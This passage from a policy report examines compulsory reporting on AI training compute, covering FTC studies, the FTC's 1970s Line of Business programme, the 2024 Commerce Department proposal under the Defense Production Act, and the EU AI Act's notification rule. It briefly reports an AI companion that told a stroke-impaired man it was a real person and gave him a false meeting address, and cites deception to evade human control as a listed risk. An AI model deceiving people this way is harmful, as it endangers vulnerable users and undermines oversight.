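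Officials can also use a count to check whether an existing reporting duty has gaps. American companies must notify the government of certain large mergers before completing them. In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list a decade of acquisitions that they had not had to report. According to the FTC staff's partnership report, there were 616. Of these, 94 exceeded the size at which the duty normally applies, and nine more would have if the companies had counted payments due later. Officials could check a compute threshold the same way, by asking developers to list the runs that fell just below it.

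### Where the answers run out

A company's answers describe what it did, but working out what its actions caused is much harder. In 2023, start-ups struggled to rent chips while large developers had favourable deals with cloud companies. The deals may have made the shortage worse, but demand for chips was so high that start-ups might have struggled anyway. To separate the effect of the deals from the effect of high demand, officials would need to know what happened at cloud companies that had no such partner.

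A study can sometimes get evidence about causes from the companies' own research. The chatbot order covers such research, including experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. If users of one version chat for longer, the difference between versions is probably the cause. A developer's experiments on the effects of adding compute could be just as informative, although the developer may have run them only on small models.

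The choice of recipients also limits what a study can show. In the partnership study, staff could see that the developers' discounted prices were lower than some advertised prices, but not whether other large customers had negotiated equally good discounts, because the study did not cover them. None of the seven recipients of the chatbot order is a toy maker. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) supported the study in March but told the FTC they were particularly worried about toys with built-in chatbots for young children.

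The definitions can also leave people out. A month earlier, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) had asked the FTC to examine the effects of AI companions on older people at risk. They described a man impaired by a stroke whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address for a meeting. The companies may have relevant complaints on file, but the FTC's order puts everyone aged 25 or over in a single group, so its statistics will not separate people of 75 from people of 30. The FTC would have to send another round of questions to get separate figures.

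Companies also can't report facts that they never recorded. Many chatbot users give a false age or none at all, so the figures by age group will rest partly on the companies' guesses. Compulsion may make a company search harder or calculate something new from old records. Under a standing duty, lawmakers can also tell companies in advance what to record.

A single study can reconstruct a past trend if the company has kept the records. The chatbot order, for example, requires monthly figures going back to 2022. But the data end when the company responds, and extending them takes another order. The FTC has done this with tobacco, which it has studied over decades.

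AI companies change their arrangements too often for a single study to stay current. Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, two months after the partnership respondents had finished sending information, so staff had to add the investment from public sources. In January 2025, four days after the report came out, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would no longer have the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, only the first chance to supply it. The report's account of exclusivity was accurate for the earlier deal but already out of date.

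### Ten questions about training runs

The sample questions below are for a study of training runs. Questions 1 to 9 would go to frontier developers and question 10 to compute providers. The order would define a run as all training of one model from first pre-training onwards, including restarts and later refinement, so that every developer counted runs the same way. The order would cover January 2025 to the date of the answer.

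| Question | Could one round of answers settle it? | How could officials check it? | When would the answer go stale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every run above 10^25 FLOP, with its dates and training compute. | Yes, for finished runs | Compare it with the compute provider's record of chips and hours | When the next large run ends, probably within months |
| 2. How did you calculate each figure, and what did you leave out? | Yes | Recalculate a few figures from the original logs | When the developer changes its method |
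| 3. Which clusters did each run use, and who owned them? | Yes | Compare it with contracts and invoices | Never for past runs; at the next contract for current ones |
| 4. What share of your computing went to experiments, long runs, refinement and serving users in each quarter? | Partly, because records may not use these categories | Compare it with internal budgets and job logs | Within two or three quarters |
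| 5. Provide all contracts for computing capacity over the next two years. | Yes, for signed contracts | Obtain the provider's copy | At the next amendment or new contract |
| 6. Which runs above 10^26 FLOP do you plan to start within a year? | No | Compare it with board papers and chip reservations | Within weeks or months |
| 7. What abilities did you predict before each run, and what did tests find afterwards? | Yes, if someone wrote the predictions down | Check the dates of the documents and repeat some tests | Slowly, though new training methods would weaken it |
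| 8. Which safeguards did you consider for each run and reject, and why? | Partly, because written reasons may be incomplete | Compare it with internal messages and employees' concerns | At the next change of policy |
| 9. Did you pause or abandon any run, and for what reason? | Yes for the event, less surely for the reason | Look for sudden drops in the provider's usage records | At the next pause |
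| 10. Which customers used more than 10,000 AI chips on one task, and when? | Only for that provider's clusters | Compare it with developers' answers to question 3 | Within a quarter |

Question 1 shows how the checks would work. Suppose a compute provider's records show that a developer used 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 80 days. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the cluster could have performed at most about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reports 1.4 × 10^26, it used about 40 per cent of the rated capacity, which is believable. If it reports 2 × 10^25, it used only about 6 per cent, and officials should ask what else the chips were doing. A report of 5 × 10^26 would exceed the cluster's maximum at that precision. The developer might have trained at a lower precision, at which the chips run faster, or used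 a second cluster that it did not list.

This check is weaker for a developer that owns its chips, such as Google, because both sets of records come from the same company. Officials could compare the answer with electricity use or chip purchases, but this would confirm only that the hardware existed and was running.

Even good answers to question 1 would soon understate the largest runs, since the partnership study was published four months after the last submissions. Researchers studying how training has changed could still use the list, but an office that has to prepare testers for the next model would need more recent information.

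That office would care most about question 6, which a study handles worst. A developer can swear truthfully in March that it plans one run for September, then start in June or double the run's size after a successful experiment. The law against wilfully false statements would not apply, because the answer was true when given. Repeating the question every quarter would help. A duty to report before a run starts would help more, because the developer would have to report its plans when they became firm.

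Question 4 would probably cause the most argument. A developer may record that a job used 2,000 chips for a week without recording whether it was an experiment or part of refining a model for release. Its staff would have to estimate the split afterwards, and companies would do this differently even if the FTC supplied the definitions. The answers would show large differences, such as whether experiments used more computing than long runs, but a gap of a few percentage points between two developers would mean little.

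Question 7 might be the most valuable for policy, because it bears on how well a run's size predicts what a model can do. It is also one of the questions developers would be most likely to contest on First Amendment grounds. If eight developers each reported four runs, officials could compare 32 cases to see whether larger runs produced more capable models and how often developers' predictions were wrong. Officials still could not tell how much of the improvement came from compute alone, because developers usually change the data and training methods at the same time.

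## The FTC's earlier annual reporting programme

The FTC used Section 6(b), the clause behind its study orders, to make several hundred manufacturers report their finances for each year from 1973 to 1977. This Line of Business programme is the closest American precedent for a standing reporting duty based on that clause. The FTC stopped collecting the data in 1981, but the Census Bureau still runs the Quarterly Financial Report, another survey that the FTC once ran under the same clause.

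### What manufacturers had to report

Many large American companies bought businesses in unrelated industries during the 1960s. Their published accounts combined the results, so outsiders could not tell which industries were unusually profitable. The FTC wanted separate figures for each line of business, meaning a company's activity in one product category. It planned to publish industry totals and use them to decide which industries to investigate.

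The FTC began with a limited survey of 345 companies for 1973. In August 1975 it ordered about 450 of the largest manufacturers to report for 1974, and it later sent orders to 481 companies for 1975 and 1976. The D.C. Circuit's *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978) describes the form's four parts: each company identified itself and its subsidiaries, described its lines of business, gave revenue, costs, profits and assets for each line, and reconciled the figures with its published accounts. All the companies used the same 260 or so manufacturing categories, which the FTC had adapted from the government's standard industrial classification. According to Pautler's *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* (2015), the returns covered more than 4,000 lines of business, or about nine per company.

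Companies had to calculate the results of each line of business as if it were a separate company, so they had to divide any costs that several lines shared. Suppose a company sells $80 million of paint and $20 million of glue, and its head office costs $10 million. If it divides that cost by sales, glue bears $2 million. If it divides the cost by staff numbers and half the staff work on glue, glue bears $5 million. The change of method alone lowers glue's reported profit by $3 million, or 15 per cent of its sales.

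Companies divided such costs in different ways. They also assigned mixed operations to the category of their main product, so a paint factory's figures might include some glue. The companies argued that industry totals built from such returns would mean little. The FTC replied that the differences would tend to cancel out over many companies and that its staff could correct for much of the rest mathematically. To limit the work, it accepted estimates where a company lacked records and told companies they did not need new accounting systems.

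### The companies go to court

About 180 companies asked the FTC to withdraw the 1974 orders. It refused, and the dispute went to the federal courts in Washington. The same litigation covered the Corporate Patterns Report, a survey in which the FTC asked more than 1,100 companies for the value of their 1972 shipments, by product.

The companies first argued that the FTC could demand reports only to investigate possible violations of the law. *In Re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1977) rejected this because Congress had also meant the FTC to take over the work of an earlier research agency that had no enforcement powers. The companies then argued that the surveys amounted to new regulations, which an agency must normally propose for public comment. The district court and the D.C. Circuit both classed the surveys as investigations,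 which are exempt from that procedure. The FTC had still published the form, received nearly 100 comments and held a hearing with twenty witnesses, which the D.C. Circuit held was more than the law required.

The courts' reasoning would help the FTC if it wanted annual reports on training compute. However, the courts relied partly on the fact that the orders concerned past years and did not dictate how companies kept their books. An order requiring developers to log every future training run in a set way would look more like a regulation.

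The two sides were far apart on cost. GAO (1979), the auditing agency of Congress, which also had to clear the form, collected the main estimates for completing one year's return:

| Who made the estimate | Cost per company |
|---|---|
| FTC, average company | $24,000, for 960 hours of work |
| FTC, the largest and most diverse companies | $75,000–100,000 |
| 17 companies that had filed and answered a 1977 survey | $1,500–100,000 |
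| Five companies in the litigation | $150,000–3 million |

Neither group of companies was representative. The 17 had already complied, while the five were trying to show the court that compliance was too expensive. The judge found no support for the $3 million figure. He thought the other four estimates were also too high, apparently because the companies had priced better data than the FTC was asking for. He concluded that even the highest estimates were negligible compared with the companies' operating budgets.

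The D.C. Circuit agreed. A company had to show that answering would threaten to disrupt or unduly hinder its normal operations, which is very hard for a large company to do. This test compares the cost with the company's size, not with the value of the data, so a court could uphold a programme that cost far more than it was worth. GAO raised this concern, reporting that the programme had cost the FTC about $1.2 million over five years, while the FTC estimated that the companies' costs for four annual returns could exceed $37 million. GAO urged the FTC to plan how to weigh the benefits against the costs. FTC staff agreed in principle but doubted that they could quantify benefits that would take many years to appear.

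The D.C. Circuit found the data reasonably relevant to the FTC's purpose and did not expect it to be perfectly reliable. The court noted that no other financial data used the same market categories for every company.

### Leaks and enforcement

The companies feared that competitors could work out an individual company's figures from the published totals. The D.C. Circuit called this objection premature. The FTC's rules already allowed it to use the returns only for statistical reports, which it had to publish in a form that did not identify any company. A company could also warn the FTC if one of its lines of business was especially easy to recognise.

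Nine of the companies, eight oil companies and General Mills, were defending antitrust cases brought by the FTC and feared that its trial lawyers would use the returns against them. In June 1978 the FTC decided that its general rules let those lawyers see information it had properly obtained elsewhere, and that it did not have to tell the company. The court still ordered the nine to report. It held that their objection concerned the use of the information and that they should raise it in the antitrust cases. A developer ordered to file annual reports during an FTC investigation would have the same fear and, under this ruling, would probably have to file them before it could object to their use.

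The U.S. Congress gave companies much firmer protection in 1980. A new law barred the FTC from disclosing identifiable line-of-business data to the public or to any other federal agency. Only designated FTC staff who had taken an oath could examine individual returns, and the FTC could use the programme's data only for statistics. By then the FTC had already won in court, and collection stopped a year later.

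### What economists learned

The lawsuits badly delayed the results. By April 1979 the FTC had published no reports, and about 40 per cent of the companies had not provided data. The FTC published its last annual report, which covered 1977, in April 1985. By then the figures were of little use to an investor choosing an industry or an official choosing a case, two of the uses the FTC had promised.

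The data's age mattered less to researchers. Economists could study the returns of individual companies if they worked for the FTC or became its consultants. F. M. Scherer, a former director of its Bureau of Economics, used them to study research spending, Anita Benvignati studied international trade, and Leonard Weiss studied how far a few companies dominated each market. In a 1987 book, Scherer and David Ravenscraft reported that businesses bought by larger companies had typically been more profitable than others in their industries before the purchase and became less profitable afterwards. Ordinary accounts could not have shown this, because they combine the results of the acquired business with the buyer's.

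The secrecy that reassured companies also limited who could check and use the data. GAO complained that nobody outside the FTC could check whether the data were reliable. Pautler, who worked at the FTC's Bureau of Economics for more than 35 years, estimates that about 20 researchers had access in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that five or six of them were active at any one time. Only two people used the data between 1998 and 2000.

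Some economists also doubted that accounting profits could reveal monopoly power, however finely a company broke them down. In 1984, Ravenscraft and William Long, the programme's manager, defended the use of such figures, but the field was already moving towards studies of prices in similar markets.

### Why collection stopped

The FTC suspended collection in 1981, after President Reagan took office, and formally voted to end it in 1984. James Miller, who became chairman in 1981, later said the main reason was political. The programme had influential opponents in Congress, and the FTC was trying to avoid unnecessary fights. Ira Millstein, a lawyer for the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, had encouraged those opponents. He had also represented companies in the lawsuit that failed to stop the programme.

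The FTC was in a weak position at the time. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel 1981) describes how industries under the agency's scrutiny had united to influence the law that renewed its authority, and persuaded Congress to restrict its work on funerals, children's advertising and product standards.

Scherer disagreed with the decision but also gave politics as the reason. He said business friends had told him privately that the returns were not very expensive, and he believed that companies mainly feared lawsuits. They had some grounds for this fear, since the FTC's annual report for 1972 had listed choosing cases as one of the programme's goals, and an FTC project to find targets with the data ran into the early 1980s. Scherer was not neutral, but the response to the Corporate Patterns Report supports his view. Companies had given the FTC similar figures for 1950 without much protest. By the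 1970s the FTC was bringing antitrust cases against whole industries, and about 390 companies, 35 per cent of the recipients, asked it to withdraw the new survey. That share was close to the 40 per cent who objected to the much harder Line of Business form.

### The survey that survived

The Quarterly Financial Report is a survey that collects companies' income statements and balance sheets. Its origins go back to 1939, and since 1947 the government has used it to publish regular totals for American corporations. The FTC ran it with the Securities and Exchange Commission until 1971 and then alone. *Public Law 97-454* (1983) moved the survey, with its staff and records, to the Department of Commerce. Congress told the department to keep the FTC's design unless circumstances changed, and set an expiry date for the survey that it has since extended. The survey later expanded into some service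 industries, according to the Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Financial Report*. The bureau's *Historical QFR Publication Summary Tables* run into 2025.

One obvious reason it survived is that its questions are simpler. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* gives the time for a return as 1.2 hours on one form and three hours on the other two. The longer forms therefore take 12 hours a year, against an average of 960 for the FTC's Line of Business form. Modern software probably accounts for part of the difference, but the main reason is that companies already prepare accounts for the whole business. The survey takes about 12,250 companies a combined total of roughly 107,000 hours a year, whereas the Line of Business form would have taken 450 manufacturers about 432,000. But companies also fought the Corporate Patterns Report, even though it was fairly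 simple.

The Quarterly Financial Report did not need a statistical agency either, since the FTC ran it for more than three decades. But moving it to the Census Bureau protected it from the cuts at the FTC, and companies seem to answer a statistical agency more readily. Many companies that resisted the Corporate Patterns Report had already given the Census Bureau much the same figures. The D.C. Circuit explained that the Census Bureau encouraged estimates and let junior staff reply without waiting for lawyers, whereas the FTC required companies to certify their answers.

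The Line of Business programme ended soon after Congress gave it very strong confidentiality protection, so secrecy alone cannot explain the outcomes. The protection might have helped if it had come before the first orders, when companies were deciding whether to resist.

The balance of political support probably best explains the different outcomes. Government statisticians used the Quarterly Financial Report to estimate corporate income in the national accounts, so they would have missed it within months if it had stopped. The Line of Business programme's defenders were mostly economists, and its benefits were years away. It also gave large companies more work and more to fear, which strengthened the opposition. The two surveys differed in too many ways to determine exactly how much each factor mattered.

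### Lessons for AI developers

The programme's most useful lesson is to ask for figures that companies already keep. A developer can calculate the total compute of a finished training run from its logs, just as a manufacturer can take its total revenue from its accounts. Dividing the compute used in a shared experiment among three later models depends on the method chosen, as it does when a manufacturer divides head office costs between its paint and glue businesses. Officials who want that split should choose the method in advance, because eight developers are too few for differences between their methods to average out.

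Before the first reports are due, Congress should also settle how officials may use them. The manufacturers had good reason to resist when the FTC wanted their data for statistics and was also looking for companies to prosecute. Officials would also need to produce useful results quickly, because a delay of more than seven years, like the one for the 1977 data, would make reports on training runs almost worthless for oversight.

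The FTC protected the manufacturers by publishing industry totals, which usually hid each company's share because there were hundreds of companies. This would not work for frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. If only two developers trained models above some level of compute, each could subtract its own compute from the published total and learn the other's.

Congress also could not simply copy the rule that limited the data to statistical use. The Quarterly Financial Report is useful even though nobody outside the collecting agency knows which company earned what. An office preparing to test a new model has to know who is training it and when the run will end, and it may have to contact that developer. It would therefore need permission to act on an individual report, which is what the manufacturers feared most.

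## The proposed quarterly reports on AI models and computing clusters

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a standing duty for AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for preparing American industry to supply the country's defence. Officials could have acted on a single company's answers. Congress had forbidden this for the Line of Business data. The duty never took effect, but the department had worked out most of the procedure.

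### The survey power in Section 705

Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if it is necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. He may require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony, according to the text on the federal government's GovInfo site. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

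PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026) summarises two conditions on the power. The responsible officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet for training runs, since the FTC had not asked about training compute.

Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also controls exports of sensitive technology. The Bureau normally uses it to survey particular industries, often at the request of the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Most surveys include questions on employment, suppliers, finances, production, research and competition, according to the Bureau's notice of the AI proposal in the Federal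 Register (2024). In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the Bureau announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations to find out what holds back 3D printing in the defence industry, Newsroom America reports. These surveys resemble FTC studies, but the AI proposal went well beyond them by calling for quarterly reports with no end date.

### What Executive Order 14110 demanded

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from two groups.

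The first group was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards for users.

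These companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the weights were kept secure. For red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, the companies had to report the results and what they had done in response.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Another part of the order dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

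Nobody can tell before a training run whether the model will pose a serious risk, so the order set provisional compute thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which reflects the worry that even narrow models can be dangerous.

The order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and a cluster half that size could do it in about two. The developer would still have to report a run on the smaller cluster, but the owner of the chips would not have to report the cluster, so officials would have no second report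 to compare with the developer's.

### The January 2024 survey

The order gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The White House said that month that the department had begun using its powers under the Act, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot.

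The Bureau did not name the survey's recipients or report their answers in that announcement or in the proposed rule. It described the survey as one of model developers, so it probably left out companies that owned large clusters but trained no such models.

In September 2024, seven months after surveying the leading developers, the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It is odd that the range still included zero. The companies' answers may not have settled the number, or the Bureau may have kept the range wide to protect them. The Bureau also wrote that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, citing Epoch AI's public tracking rather than its own survey. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies' answers added to what independent researchers already knew.

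The pilot showed that the government could send AI developers compulsory questions within three months of deciding to. The FTC would have needed about three months for the public comment periods alone if it had sought a new clearance to question ten or more companies.

### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The Bureau published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024. The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The definition of a company included universities, research centres and other non-profit bodies.

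Anyone in these groups would have had to notify the Bureau if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. This trigger was simpler because a company would not have had to decide first whether its model met the order's long definition of a dual-use foundation model. The Bureau also changed some of the order's thresholds.

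| Threshold | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, ignoring the extra speed that chips gain by skipping zeros |
| Network speed within the cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
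| Location of the cluster | One data centre | No such condition |

The higher network speed would have excluded some older clusters, while dropping the single data centre requirement could have brought in clusters spread over several buildings. The Bureau did not explain either change or specify whether the speed meant that of one connection or of all a machine's connections combined. The difference matters for servers built around Nvidia's older A100 chip, which typically had eight connections of 200 gigabits per second each. A cluster of them would fall below the limit if the Bureau counted one connection and far above it if it counted all eight.

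Companies would have sent their notices by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The Bureau would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and the Bureau could have kept sending it back until it was complete. Companies would have had seven days to answer any further questions clarifying an answer, though they could have asked for more time. The Bureau set no deadline for sending its questions.

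Suppose a developer decides in February to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in August. It has to notify the Bureau by 15 April, because that notice covers plans up to 15 October. If the Bureau sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due by 31 May. Even after a round of clarification in June, officials would know about the run several weeks before it began and could have testers ready.

The timetable works badly when a developer starts a run soon after deciding on it. A developer that decides on 20 April to start a run on 10 May has just missed one deadline for notices, and its next notice is not due until 15 July. If the Bureau sends questions on 1 August, it might not get the answers until 31 August. A 100-day run would have ended on 18 August. The Bureau could have closed this gap by requiring developers, in addition to the quarterly notices, to notify it before starting any run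 above the threshold.

It was also unclear whether a company would have to list a run that began and ended between two notices. The Bureau wrote in its explanation that companies would report both what they had done during the quarter and what they planned, but the binding paragraph on the contents of a notice mentioned only plans.

The detailed questions had to cover subjects from the order, such as security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the Bureau could add others. The list of required subjects did not include a cluster's location or capacity, although the order required owners to report both, so the Bureau would have had to add questions about them.

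A company that had sent a notice but had nothing new above the thresholds had to confirm this for the next seven quarters before it could stop filing, so officials would notice if a known developer stopped reporting early. But a company that had never crossed a threshold did not have to file anything, so officials could not tell whether a company that had never filed was below the thresholds or breaking the rule.

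The Bureau planned to run the reports under a clearance that the White House budget office had already approved for its industry surveys. It expected respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on them. It set no special penalty, so the Act's general one would have applied. The maximum fine for refusing information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The FTC's daily penalties would exceed that within weeks. A deliberate refusal is also a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

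### Objections to the proposal

The Bureau took public comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the data, and where it should set the thresholds. Agencies normally answer comments when they publish a final rule. The Bureau never published one, so it never gave a formal reply on these subjects or on the proposal's legal basis.

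It is unclear whether a law about defence production can legally support continuing oversight of AI safety. Much of the Act concerns government contracts, loans and supplies. A company could argue that quarterly red-team results have little to do with any of these, and that the 2003 amendment allows studies of an industry but not permanent supervision. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. He is criticising subsidies, but the same worry applies to compulsory reports if almost any important technology counts as defence.

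The Bureau's proposal said that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will want more capable models. It argued that the government therefore needs to know which American companies can supply such models, how reliable the models are and how well their developers protect them from attack. It added that the government must also prepare defence companies for enemies who use similar models to develop weapons. The Bureau described the reports as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, which brought them closer to the wording of the 2003 amendment.

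This reasoning is convincing for the size of training runs and the location of clusters, which bear directly on what American industry can produce. It is weaker for "other information" about safety and reliability, which could include problems of no military interest. The Bureau cited the part of the Act's definition of national defence that covers military production and homeland security. It could have strengthened its case by also citing the sentence on protecting critical infrastructure, which would support questions about cyberattacks. No court ruled on the matter, but judges would probably have upheld the basic questions, given how lenient the Supreme Court was towards the FTC in *Morton Salt*.

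Several terms were too vague for a company to be sure what it had to report. The Bureau did not explain how firm a plan had to be before a company had to report it. A chief executive's hope, a reservation of chips and an approved budget could each count as a plan, and they may be months apart. The proposal defined "knowledge", using a definition from the export rules, but the word did not appear in the reporting paragraphs.

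The term "training run" caused a similar problem. The Bureau defined it as any process by which a model learns from data, including later refinement, but did not make clear whether companies should add the stages together. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for refinement, the total is above the threshold but neither stage is. The Bureau did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition, a very common step, counts as two operations, so companies could not halve their totals by counting it as one.

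Quarterly reporting would have been a nuisance for a company that trains large models all the time, because each notice could bring new questions to answer within 30 days. The Bureau argued that fixed dates would help companies plan and still give officials timely information. Annual reports would take less work but would be out of date for much of the year. The Bureau reduced the work of quarterly reporting by letting companies with no changes just confirm that nothing had changed.

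The proposal gave too little thought to security. The Bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it, yet it wanted companies to announce their planned runs and clusters by email. It promised to choose a method for submitting the detailed answers later and to treat everything as confidential. Even so, the reports would have put the locations of the largest clusters and details of the defences around the most valuable models in one office, giving foreign intelligence services good reason to break in.

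The questions posed a different problem for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Asking who owns the weights and how they are protected makes sense before release but means little afterwards, when thousands of people may hold copies. A short exemption for released weights would have solved this without exempting the training run.

The broad definition of a company covered universities, but they were unlikely to reach 10^26 operations. The separate survey of biological models was more likely to affect them. About 53 Nvidia A100 chips, running at their rated speed, can perform 10^23 operations in ten weeks. A well-funded university laboratory could manage that, but it would be much less likely than Google to have lawyers who could answer within 30 days. The Bureau had not published that survey's questions or deadlines.

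The case for the proposal was still good. It would have given officials a regular view of planned runs, which voluntary disclosure had failed to provide, and it would have collected information from both developers and cluster owners, as Sastry and colleagues had recommended earlier in 2024. Most of its defects were drafting problems that the Bureau could have corrected in a final rule, but only Congress or the courts could settle the legal doubt.

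### After the order's revocation

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized the rule. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. Because a proposed rule is not binding, no company has ever had to file a quarterly report under it.

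The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but the Commerce Department still has the power to collect them. Congress created that power in Section 705, and a 2012 order that Trump left in place gave it to the department. A president could restore the reports with a new order. In his June 2026 order, Trump instead chose voluntary access to models.

The Act has an expiry date, which Congress keeps postponing. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December Congress moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of the same report.

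The latest extension of the Act runs to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the resulting stopgap law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes it extended. Congress now has to deal with the Act alongside government funding and several other laws that expire on the same day, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes.

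Section 705 is therefore in force in November 2026. Under its own terms, the power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, so it survived the gap in autumn 2025. If Congress let the Act lapse again in December, the Bureau could apparently still require information until December 2028, although it would become harder to justify a survey as necessary for administering a law that had mostly expired.

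The government could also fall back on a nearly identical power in the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4818* describes this power, which does not expire with the Defense Production Act. The statute's definition of national defence covers military and atomic energy programmes, stockpiling and space, but not homeland security, so the power would be less suited to asking whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons.

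House bill H.R. 7688 would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000. It would also create a committee on emerging technology to consider AI and other fields. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill mentions no reporting duty for AI developers. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

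A president can start collecting information under an existing power much faster than Congress can pass a new law. The Bureau sent its survey within three months of Biden's order. It took more than ten months to propose turning the survey into a standing duty, and almost 15 months after the order it still had no final rule. Two months before the proposal appeared, the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, so companies could already see that the duty might not last.

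A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, because the new administration would have had to publish another rule to repeal it. But officials could have stopped sending the detailed questions, and companies would then have had to send little more than a short email every quarter. A duty written into a statute gives officials less room to do this, especially if the law lists what each report must contain, though a president can still enforce a statute weakly.

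Executive authority alone seems adequate for a single survey, which can be useful even if the next president never repeats it. It suits a standing duty poorly, because the reports become more valuable over several years and companies must keep records the same way throughout for the figures to be comparable. Developers who expect the duty to disappear at the next election have little reason to set up such records. The Bureau might have learned more by repeating the January survey in the summer of 2024, while it drafted the rule, because it would then have had two sets of answers to compare before the order ended.

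## Reporting duties now in force or before legislatures

The Commerce Department's reporting duty ended with the executive order it depended on, but the European Union put a similar duty into legislation. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of any model above a compute threshold, even if training has not finished. Laws in American states and South Korea, and several bills in Congress, also use training compute to define which companies they cover, but most of them require information about risks and accidents rather than about the training run.

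### Notification in the European Union

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate models below it.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this early because they reserve computing for a large run well in advance, and so know its approximate size before it ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how to count the compute and tell developers to estimate it before the main pre-training run starts.

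Article 52 avoids the gap in the 2024 proposal's quarterly timetable because its deadline depends on when the developer decides to start a run. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a run on 10 May would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, six days before the run began.

The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the run's start date, its location or the chips used. A developer could argue that it need only show that the total exceeds 10^25, which would not distinguish a run of 2 × 10^25 from one fifty times larger. A developer is also allowed to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

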